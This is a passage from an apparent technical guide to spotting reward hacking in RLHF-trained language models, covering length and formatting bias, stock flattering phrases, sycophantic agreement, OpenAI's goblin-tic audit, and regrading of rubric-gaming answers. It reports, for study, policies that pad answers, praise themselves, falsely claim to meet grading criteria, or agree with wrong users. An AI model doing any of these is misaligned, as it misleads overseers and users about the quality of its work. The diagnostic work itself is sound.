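| Multilingual reward model | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Baseline reward model | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

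The English reward model produced the most heavily formatted policy by raw counts, but the baseline produced the most heavily formatted one by density, at least for bold and lists. The English-trained policy more than doubled its list items, but its answers grew even faster, so list density fell by almost a third. Headers rose on both measures under the English reward model. A developer who logged only density could wrongly conclude that the policy was using fewer lists, and one who logged only raw counts could miss how densely the baseline-trained policy uses bold text.

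The researchers trace these changes to the preference data. In the English parts, preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones and had more of every kind of mark. They suspect that the reward model learned this preference and that online training then exploited it, making answers far longer than the preferred ones in the data, which averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters.

In the multilingual part, preferred answers were only 4% longer but had 263% more headers, and headers were the only mark that increased after training. Bold doesn't fit this pattern, since preferred multilingual answers had 77% more of it, yet it fell slightly on this benchmark. The gap in headers also looks smaller as a count, at 0.33 per preferred answer against 0.09 per rejected one.

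### Reading a format flag at matched length

Formatted answers tend to be long, so a count of formatting marks can easily reflect a length bias instead of a formatting bias. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, separates the two by providing correct and incorrect answers in three versions: concise, long, and long with markdown. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues ran their English reward model on it, the model scored a concise correct answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time. This dropped to 54.9% when the wrong answer was long and had markdown.

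Markdown accounted for only 4.9 points of that 29.7-point drop, because a long wrong answer without markdown had already brought the figure down to 59.8%. When the correct answer was also long, adding markdown to the wrong one lowered the figure by 7.5 points. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang also found, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, that length was the dominant style factor in human votes.

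A developer can match lengths by sorting the rollouts for each prompt into narrow length bands and comparing formatted answers with plain ones inside each band. Another way is to strip the marks from an answer and score it again. The average change in score,

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - R(x,y^{-k})\big]$$

where $y^{-k}$ is the answer without feature $k$, estimates what the reward model pays for that feature. Nearly all the words stay the same, so length hardly matters.

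Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, applied this test to 18,537 answers from trained policies. Deleting headers and bold lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting all of them together lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops. The reward model seems to reward mostly the presence of some visible structure, so an answer keeps much of the credit when only one kind of mark is deleted. A developer who deletes one kind at a time will therefore underestimate their combined effect.

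The strip test also can't predict everything that training will do. The same researchers made reward models that valued formatting more or less than the original, by adjusting the labels on pairs that differed only in their formatting marks. When they trained policies against these models for 200 steps, the length of the answers also changed. A forecast based only on the new value of formatting explained 7% of that change, while one based on the covariance between length and the change in reward explained 84%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to longer answers with headers also scoring higher under the altered models. A reward edit aimed only at formatting can therefore change the length of answers, so length and formatting counts need to be logged together.

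### Turning down the signal inside the reward model

Shinoda and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to style without retraining them. They measured five features: length in characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, double asterisks, and overlap (the share of an answer's tokens that also appear in the prompt). Two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX, each scored five answers per prompt, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The table shows how often the higher-scoring answer had more of each feature, leaving out pairs with equal amounts.

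| Reward model | Length | Paragraph breaks | Overlap | Exclamation marks | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 54.9% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 67.6% | 65.3% |
| GRM, edited | 51.7% | 52.1% | 56.0% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 57.4% | 54.6% | 52.0% | 67.1% |
| FsfairX, edited | 63.4% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 68.3% |

Bold was strongly associated with winning in both models. The association also reduced accuracy. On RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers, FsfairX was right 90.8% of the time when the better answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer.

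Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity rose or fell with each feature across 500 examples. They then fixed those neurons at their median values, so that the neurons no longer responded to the answer. They edited 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's. As the table shows, the edit reduced GRM's dependence on length, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks but barely changed its dependence on bold, and FsfairX hardly changed. The researchers suggest that they edited too few neurons in FsfairX.

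Editing GRM also had only a small effect on the trained policies. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, averaged 14.8 double asterisks per answer before training, 21.2 after DPO on GRM's rankings and 20.1 after DPO on the edited GRM's rankings. The number of paragraph breaks, however, returned almost to its original level with the edited GRM. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, so the edit did little harm, but it only partly reduced the dependence on style.

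A plain length penalty on GRM's scores cut the double asterisks further, to 18.3. But the answers became 22% shorter while the asterisks fell by only 14%, so the bolding became denser.

Most of the neurons they identified were in the early layers, which tend to process surface features of text. Using a different method, *SteerRM* (2026) also reports early-layer features that respond to double asterisks in unrelated texts and are shared across reward models. If reward models detect the marks at this shallow level, a simple counter measures at least roughly what they detect.

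### Which prompts call for structure

How much formatting is excessive depends on what the response is for. Numbered steps help someone changing a tyre, because the order matters and they will keep looking away and coming back. A table suits a comparison of four phones on price, weight and battery life. Reference material, such as a list of keyboard shortcuts, is hard to use as prose. Markdown adds little to a yes-or-no question, a single fact, a message of condolence or a short story.

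Many prompts fall in between. One example in *From Lists to Emojis* asks for five countries that start with S, and either a numbered list or a comma-separated line would be fine. HelpSteer3-Preference has a harder case, a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music as letters. After training on the English reward model, the policy added headed sections on how the notation works, how to play the tune and how to compose another. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that beginners may need the explanation and other readers can skip it. Their defence is reasonable, since people often choose structured answers, but a user who only wanted the tune has a lot of text to skip.

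A rule can search the prompt for words like "steps", "compare" or "table" and allow more formatting when it finds them. It will miss "How do I change a tyre?", which needs steps without asking for them. Comparing the policy's answer with the SFT model's answer to the same prompt handles this better. If the SFT model also wrote numbered steps, the rule shouldn't flag the policy's steps. The rule should use the difference between the two formatting counts, not the ratio used for length, because the SFT model's count is often zero. If the plain bread answer came from the SFT model, the padded one has seven more headers, bold spans and list items in total than its baseline, though the question needed none.

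## How are stock hedges and flattering phrases flagged?

Some of the padding in the bread answer would fit almost any reply. The answer opens with "Great question! It's smart of you to think about this", and near the end it adds "it's important to note that" and "I hope this helps!" These phrases take up 19 of the answer's 83 words. A list of known phrases can catch them, but a repetition rule can't because each occurs only once.

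Finding stock phrases is easy, but it's harder to decide whether a match is a problem. "See a doctor" is boilerplate in an answer about sore legs from running, but it's the most important part of an answer about chest pain. People also say "great question", so a single use doesn't show that a model is exploiting the reward. Using the same opener in most of its answers is much better evidence.

### Writing the list

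A list for chat answers might cover four kinds of phrase.

| Kind | Typical wording | Usual place | A match that does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of the question | "Great question!" | First sentence | Feedback on an exam question a teacher has drafted |
| Praise of the answer | "This is a comprehensive overview" | Closing lines or a note | A description of somebody else's report |
| Stock disclaimer | "Consult a professional before acting" | Closing lines | Advice on combining two medicines |
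| Generic reassurance | "Your feelings are valid" | First or closing lines | A reply to someone who doubts exactly that |

The simplest rule searches for fixed strings, but a small change of wording defeats it. A regular expression, which is a pattern that can match several variants, does better. After converting the answer to lower case, a developer might use this one for praise of the question:

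```
^(that's an? |this is an? |what an? )?(really |very )?(good|great|interesting) question\b
```

The caret limits matches to the start of the answer. Each question mark makes the letter or group before it optional, and `\b` requires the word to end there, so "questions" doesn't match. The pattern catches "Great question!" and "That's a really good question" but misses "I love that you asked this".

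Restricting where a pattern can match prevents many false positives. Without the caret, the pattern would flag a history essay for mentioning "the great question of the 1850s". Patterns for praise of the answer can run on just the last few sentences. Position helps less with disclaimers, which can appear anywhere.

Someone has to list the phrases before a rule can flag them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, describes one way to collect hedges. The researchers took phrases from earlier studies, used chat assistants to suggest more, asked a linguist to check the list, and counted matches with regular expressions. The frequency of hedges differed between subject areas, so a rate that is normal in one may be high in another.

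### From a match to a habit

Suppose the SFT model opens 2% of its answers with "great question". Ten answers to unrelated prompts then have an 18% chance of including the opener at least once, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of including it five or more times. If the policy uses it in five of ten such answers, it has almost certainly begun using the opener more often since reward training began.

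With more prompts, a developer can compare the two models directly. Both answer the same prompts, and the rule computes

$$\text{lift} = \frac{n_{\text{policy}} + 1}{n_{\text{SFT}} + 1}$$

where each $n$ is the number of answers that contain the phrase. If the phrase occurs in 20 of the SFT model's 1,000 answers and 300 of the policy's, the lift is 301/21, or about 14. Adding one to each count avoids division by zero and keeps rare phrases from dominating the list. A phrase that goes from no answers to three has a lift of only 4.

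A rule can also sort prompts by subject and count the subjects in which a phrase has become more common. "Consult a doctor" might belong in 40% of answers about symptoms, but not in 40% of answers about tax, baking and Python. The stock phrases in OpenAI's 2020 summaries would have failed this check. A neutral opener such as "Okay" can spread in the same way, and would be detectable only from its rate.

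Overtrained models have also produced boilerplate reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", according to *Constitutional AI*, a summary of a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. The method trains a model on preference labels from another language model, which applies a written list of principles. The sentence might comfort someone in distress, so flagging every use would be a mistake. It looks much more like an exploit when the user hasn't mentioned any distress.

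### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The most detailed public audit of a verbal habit is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), which explains why the company's models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look especially alarming at the time, because a rare word can still be rare after a large percentage increase.

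The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4 the following March. This time, the company broke the matches down by setting and found that they clustered in "Nerdy", a personality users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. But Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which alone could have caused the concentration.

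To see whether training was also responsible, OpenAI looked at the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

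If the words had no effect on the reward, outputs containing them would score higher in about half the datasets. The 76.2% figure is hard to weigh because OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the average difference in score. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with outputs containing the words scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and the words had no effect, a result of 16 or more out of 21 would occur about 1.3% of the time. Even with this few datasets, the result would be fairly good evidence that the reward favoured these outputs.

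The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the words "goblin" and "gremlin" during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Its explanation is that the habit transferred and was then reinforced. Rewarded answers contained the words, so later rollouts used them more often, and some of those rollouts became examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many uses of both words.

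This weakens the comparison with the SFT model, because the policy's rate will look normal if the SFT model has already learned the habit from old rollouts. An older model or human-written text is a safer baseline for phrases that may have spread this way.

The search also added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so listing every animal would have flagged a lot of ordinary answers. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of matches for each new word.

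OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The company added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". A word list cannot apply that exception, because doing so requires a judgement about what the user asked.

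### Does the phrase itself earn the reward?

The method used for length also works for any phrase on a list. For each prompt, a developer splits the rollouts into those with the phrase and those without, then compares the average rewards. The comparison again has to stay within one prompt.

The difference can even give a rough forecast. For a phrase that is either present or absent, the covariance formula for answer length becomes

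$$\Delta p \approx \beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar{R}_{\text{with}} - \bar{R}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the share of answers to the prompt that contain the phrase and $\beta$ is again the step size. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 1, a phrase in 1% of answers gains about 0.1 percentage points in a step. A phrase in 50% of answers gains 2.5 points. A rewarded phrase therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, which is also when a developer is most likely to dismiss it.

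The forecast works whatever the reason for the higher scores, but the difference in scores doesn't show that the phrase itself raises them. Answers with goblins may be more playful throughout, and the Nerdy reward may have given higher scores for the playfulness. To test the phrase, a developer has to delete it from an answer and score the answer again, as with headers and bold text. This is easy for "Great question!" because the rest of the answer stays the same, but removing a goblin metaphor means rewriting the sentence.

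A stricter version makes the edit in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. A second model then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. When GPT-4o proposed features for the reward model FsfairX, both edits moved the score as expected only 36% of the time. A smaller model that the researchers trained to propose features reached 48%.

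Clumsy edits may have caused some of those failures. Still, most plausible guesses about what raises a reward model's score failed the test, so it makes sense to test a phrase before penalising it.

### Rules against praise and self-praise

Two published training projects had explicit rules against flattery. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues describe one in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). They used rubric scores to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on writing and other open-ended tasks. In early runs, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers read rollouts with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks, and wrote a "defence rubric" for the later stages of training. The rubric checks for praise of the user's question and of the answer itself.

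To catch flattery, the rubric isolates the opening sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break. It flags the sentence only if it refers to the user's question and praises it with a word like "great", "interesting" or "important". "This is a great question" is flagged, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" isn't, because it praises the field.

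For praise of the answer, the rubric covers the whole text and looks for three patterns:

- a statement that "this response" (or article, document or content) is good in some way
- a note, starting with "Note:" or an asterisk, that praises the answer's completeness, structure or sources
- a bold label followed by similar praise, such as a "Tone" line that calls the response objective

A flagged answer gets no reward, whatever its other merits. Huang and colleagues describe the check as a deterministic filter, but the version they print is a prompt instructing a language model to carry out these steps. A model can recognise rewordings that a regular expression would miss, but it requires an extra model call for each rollout and may not treat identical cases alike.

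Huang and colleagues credit the rubric with more stable training, longer runs and an end to sudden jumps in reward. The later stages also used different tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rubric.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) has two similar rules. During training, K2 judged pairs of its own answers against a set of rubrics. One rule barred answers from opening with compliments to the user or the question. The other barred any sentence or clause that explains why the response is good or how it met the request. It is broader than the rule in the defence rubric because a sentence can break it without containing a word of praise, as in "This answer covers both storage and freezing, as you asked."

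Both sets of rules catch "Great question!" in the padded bread answer. If the answer had opened with "It's smart of you to think about this", only the Kimi rule would clearly apply, because that sentence praises the user rather than the question. Neither covers "I hope this helps!", because it doesn't praise anything.

Self-praise can raise an answer's reward because a judge may accept the answer's claims about itself as evidence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool rubric graders. Moonshot had a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and *OPD Before RL* (2026) uses keyword matching to find claims of correctness before regrading the answers.

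### Stock disclaimers and real uncertainty

Hedges need more care than compliments because some hedges are true and useful. In an example from He and colleagues, a user reports that a model used to score 68% and should now score around 70%, with about 2 percentage points of variation between runs, and asks what to expect. "Around 70%, give or take two points" states what the evidence supports, while "Results may vary" would be a stock hedge. One of the researchers' rewritten answers claims "roughly 80–90% confidence", which sounds careful but has no basis in the question.

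A developer can roughly separate stock hedges from informative ones by checking whether the hedge would still make sense in an answer on another subject. "Results may vary" fits nearly anywhere, while "give or take two points" makes sense only for particular questions. A better check is to compare the policy's accuracy with and without hedges on questions with known answers. If it is right 90% of the time when it doesn't hedge and 55% of the time when it does, its hedges help the user judge which answers to trust, but they don't if both figures are 80%.

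Much of the evidence suggests that reward models penalize expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with ones that contained "strengtheners", which express certainty, or "weakeners", which express doubt. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for those with strengtheners and −1.86 for those with weakeners. Human annotators in the study showed no preference for strengtheners but were also biased against weakeners, so the reward model may have learned its penalty for doubt from people.

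*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different stated confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently favoured the higher scores, even on answers that the benchmark marked as the worse of a pair.

Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five in *One Bias After Another*, including the leader of a major benchmark, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

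The researchers then found the direction in each model's activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. After the edit, each model tended to score direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it hadn't. The reward models apparently had some information about which answers were doubtful, but the bias against hedging had obscured it.

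Not every reward model penalizes caution. He and colleagues identified six possible exploits in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including assertive wording and precise-sounding uncertainty, like the "80–90% confidence" above. These two can coexist if the model rewards anything that sounds expert, though the six exploits were drawn from only 50 pairs of answers.

Rubrics can reward stock disclaimers directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case study in which 8.4% of the rubric's weight was on the presence of safety advice, such as telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. A policy can earn those points by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, regardless of the user's actual risk.

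So a developer needs to know whether a scorer rewards or penalizes hedges before adding a rule about them. If the reward model already penalizes "I'm not sure", a rule that penalizes hedging makes the policy even more overconfident. The two rules printed in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* don't mention hedges, but its discussion of limitations says that the rules also prohibit disclaimers and phrases like "I might be wrong". The report warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result.

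A phrase list should probably include whole disclaimers and leave out words like "may" and "probably". A judge can apply a finer distinction if its instructions are not to reward either generic reassurance or unsupported certainty, as in one judge prompt from *MetaRubric* (2026).

### Agreement without compliments

Flattering words are only one form of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose a user writes, "I keep my bread in the fridge because it stays fresh longer there. That's right, isn't it?" The reply "Yes, the fridge is the best place for it" is wrong, but a phrase list wouldn't catch it. The list would flag "Great question! Actually, bread goes stale faster in the fridge," even though that reply corrects the user.

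Fein and colleagues measured this kind of agreement in their five reward models. They kept only questions that a model got right on its own, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each model agreed with the suggestion.

| Reward model | Suggestion was wrong | Suggestion was right |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
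| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The first column should be zero, since each model had already picked the correct answer when nobody suggested one. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always agreed with users who were right, but more than half the time it also agreed with users who were wrong. A policy trained against it could learn to agree with users without using any flattering phrases.

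Fein and colleagues couldn't use the edit that worked for hedging to reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This makes sense, because agreeing with a correct user is part of a good answer, while a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" can be separated from the rest of the answer.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a different edit, which changes only the final layer of the reward model. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated policies trained with an edited reward model as less sycophantic. That rating may reflect fewer compliments as well as less false agreement.

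A developer needs questions with known answers to catch false agreement. The policy can answer each question twice, once as a plain question and once with a wrong suggestion from the user. The developer then measures how often a correct answer changes to match the suggestion.

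## How much of the apparent reward gain do these rules explain?

Suppose a policy's average reward rises from 1 to 2 during training, while its answers double in length and gain three bullet points each. Rules that count words and bullets can measure these changes, but the counts don't show how much of the reward increase came from the added length and bullets, because the policy may also have become more accurate.

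Researchers have estimated how much of the gain these rules explain in two ways. They compare answers of the same length from before and after training to see how much of the gain is left, or they flag answers that show a known exploit, have a judge grade them again without giving credit for it, and see how far the average falls. The estimates range from about 1% of the gain to all of it.

### Comparing answers of similar length

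Singhal and colleagues matched answers by length. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human preferences between pairs of answers. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes as the preference labels. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers and was prompted to make one of them worse.

The researchers sampled 500 answers each from the SFT model and the trained policy and sorted them by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the trained policy's. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bucket, is the non-length reward gain. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that remains at matched length.

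An invented example with two buckets shows how this works.

| Bucket | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 answers, average reward 0 | 20 answers, average reward 0.1 |
| Long | 20 answers, average reward 1 | 80 answers, average reward 1.1 |

The overall average reward rose from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But short and long answers each improved by only 0.1, so the gain not due to length is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 86% comes from writing more long answers, which already scored higher before training.

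The split is exact if both models supply the same number of answers and both appear in every bucket. With $p_b$ and $q_b$ as the shares of answers in bucket $b$ before and after training, and $r_b$ and $r'_b$ as their average rewards,

$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{p_b+q_b}{2}\,(r'_b - r_b)}_{\text{non-length gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\,\frac{r_b+r'_b}{2}}_{\text{shift in length}}$$

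The choice of weights matters when some buckets improve more than others. For example, if short answers don't improve and long ones improve by 0.2, the non-length share is 13% with the pooled weights, 5% with the SFT model's weights and 21% with the trained policy's.

These are the results for the real policies. The last column comes from runs with the higher KL penalty, which was meant to keep the policy closer to the SFT model.

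| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, PPO | Total gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Share with high KL price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

At matched length, almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT disappears, while about half of the gain on Stack remains. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy could gain less reward by writing more. The reward for answers to technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

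The WebGPT and Stack figures are based on little evidence, because few of the policy's answers were as short as the SFT model's, and a length bucket with answers from only one model allows no comparison. The high KL penalty helps on WebGPT, where it kept the average answer to 120 tokens. The total gain in that run was 0.20, of which 0.03 was within buckets. The within-bucket share of the WebGPT gain could therefore be 2% or 15%, but length accounts for most of the gain in both runs. On Stack, the high penalty only brought the average down to 250 tokens, so the overlap is probably still poor. The average rewards reported for the main comparison also imply somewhat different total gains, of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.1, so it's best not to read much into the decimals.

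Before using this method on a newer model, a developer should check which text the scorer reads. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes responses that grew quickly during training against a judge. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, and the judge scored only the answer. Those extra tokens couldn't have directly raised the score, so they shouldn't be counted in the buckets.

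### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks at nothing but length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, the reward is 0.64 for a 100-token answer, 1 for a 156-token answer and 0.53 for a 230-token answer. The formula gives correct and wrong answers of the same length the same reward.

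The researchers then compared each policy with the SFT model on 500 prompts, using a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won, with its average response length in tokens in brackets. A policy only as good as the SFT model would win 50%.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
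| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL term | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. With 500 prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about four points either way, so the differences between the top two rows are too small to be meaningful.

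Length alone doesn't explain the annotators' preferences in the other rows. On RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 117 tokens and won 52% of the time, while answers from the formula-trained policy were shorter and won 64%. Training towards a length seems to have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL term is the cause. Padding with repeated text would take the policy far from the SFT model, so the term may lead it to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

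The experiment is therefore better evidence about the reward model than about the answers. By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of preferences gave no improvement over a target length alone. The ordinary policy's extra 130 tokens on WebGPT could still contain useful information, and the simulated annotators may have their own length biases.

### How closely the reward follows length

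A learned reward can correlate with length much more strongly than the preferences it was trained on do. Always picking the longer answer gives a crude baseline for how well the reward model predicts preferences.

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

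The correlation is an average over sets of eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores rose strongly with length.

To see why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model ranked each training pair over several passes through the data. Its confidence stayed near zero for most pairs. Where it was confident, it had usually scored the longer answer higher, including in most of its confident mistakes. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns it could learn easily. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

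A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for roughly half the variance in reward among answers to one prompt (0.72 squared is 0.52). This is consistent with the finding that length accounts for nearly all of the gain. Suppose a reward depends equally on length and accuracy, and training can make the policy write more but can't make it more accurate. Length would then explain half the variance between answers but the entire gain. A developer therefore can't use the correlation to estimate length's share of the gain.

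The direction of the length bias also depends on what the reward is for. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so rewarding harmlessness can favor shorter answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, its correlation with length was about −0.3, and PPO against it didn't make answers longer.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports an even closer link to length. It fitted a scorer to tell expert answers from a model's, using only an answer's length and its mix of five topics. The scores correlated with length at 0.92 or more, partly because the scorer had few other features to use. But in training runs with a reward that stayed fixed, answers also grew longer and moved away from the lengths that experts wrote.

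### Flagging answers and grading them again

Length matching needs a feature that both models show, so it doesn't suit an exploit that hardly exists before training. *OPD Before RL*, published in October 2026, studied such an exploit, in which answers falsely claim to meet the grading criteria.

The researchers trained policies on RubricHub Science, a set of science questions with weighted criteria, and Qwen3-32B judged the answers. Before reinforcement learning, each policy learned from a larger teacher model that could see the criteria. In the imitation run, the policy learned to reproduce the teacher's complete answers. In the distillation run, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

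One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The imitation-run policy wrote that its answer contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The distillation-run policy wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

Keyword and phrase matching flagged answers that mentioned the rubric or included a statement that the answer was correct, well structured, long enough or in line with numerical requirements. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers. It was instructed not to give credit for such statements alone, and had to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or contained a request for an answer but no answer. Unflagged answers kept their scores.

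| Measure | Imitation run | Distillation run |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score before regrading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The imitation-run figures come from 4,096 answers, 3,082 of which were flagged. The new instructions alone lowered the score to 0.422, and the quotation check accounted for the remaining 0.018 of the drop. The average drop among flagged answers was 0.57.

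By then the original score was also a poor training signal. In 41% of the imitation run's groups, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from.

In this imitation run, the researchers told the teacher to maximise the rubric score, and they suspect that the policy picked up claims of compliance from the teacher's answers. In another run, they asked the teacher just to write a complete answer, and the policy developed a different exploit. It wrote outlines that told the reader to discuss wear levelling in solid-state drives or to provide a numerical example, without doing either itself.

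The rule for outlines flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with an instruction such as "Discuss" or "Provide". It flagged 42.6% of answers late in that run, and regrading cut the average reward from 0.677 to 0.362. The researchers note that the rule can also flag proper advice on a procedure, which is one reason they regraded the answers instead of giving them zero.

If the stricter judge also marks down sound answers, the fall in reward after regrading overstates the exploit. The tiny fall in the distillation run doesn't rule this out, because only 1.7% of those answers were regraded, and they lost roughly 0.3 each. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would be a better test. If those also lost 0.3, much of the fall in the imitation run would be due to the judge grading all answers more harshly.

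### A share of the score is not a share of the gain

Regrading removed 51% of the imitation run's score. Claims of compliance may explain a different share of the run's gain, because the policy's starting score wasn't zero.

*OPD Before RL* reports best scores before reinforcement learning, with the same judge, of 0.416 for imitation and 0.482 for distillation. Measured from these starting points, the judge's scores rose almost equally in the two runs, by 0.414 for imitation and 0.412 for distillation. After regrading, the change is −0.012 for the imitation run and 0.407 for the distillation run. On these numbers, the flagged claims account for the whole apparent gain in the imitation run and about 1% of it in the distillation run.

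This calculation is rough. The starting scores come from held-out questions and the later ones from answers sampled during training. The starting scores are also without regrading. If $S$ is a score and $S'$ the same score after regrading, the share of the gain that the exploit explains is

$$1 - \frac{S'_{\text{after}} - S'_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

Some of the imitation-trained model's answers may have contained empty claims before reinforcement learning began. If regrading had lowered that model's score from 0.416 to, say, 0.35, the real gain would be 0.054 and empty claims would explain 87% of the apparent gain.

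Scores still rose under a more lenient judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded answers to held-out questions, again without credit for empty claims. With Qwen2.5-3B, the imitation-trained policy scored 0.606 before reinforcement learning and 0.682 after it. With the 7B model, the scores were 0.682 and 0.815. GPT-4o-mini could withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that an answer had put a claim in place of content, which may explain part of the difference between the judges. Empty claims probably explain most of the imitation run's apparent gain, but concluding that they explain all of it requires trusting the stricter judge.

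### When length, lists and phrases rise together

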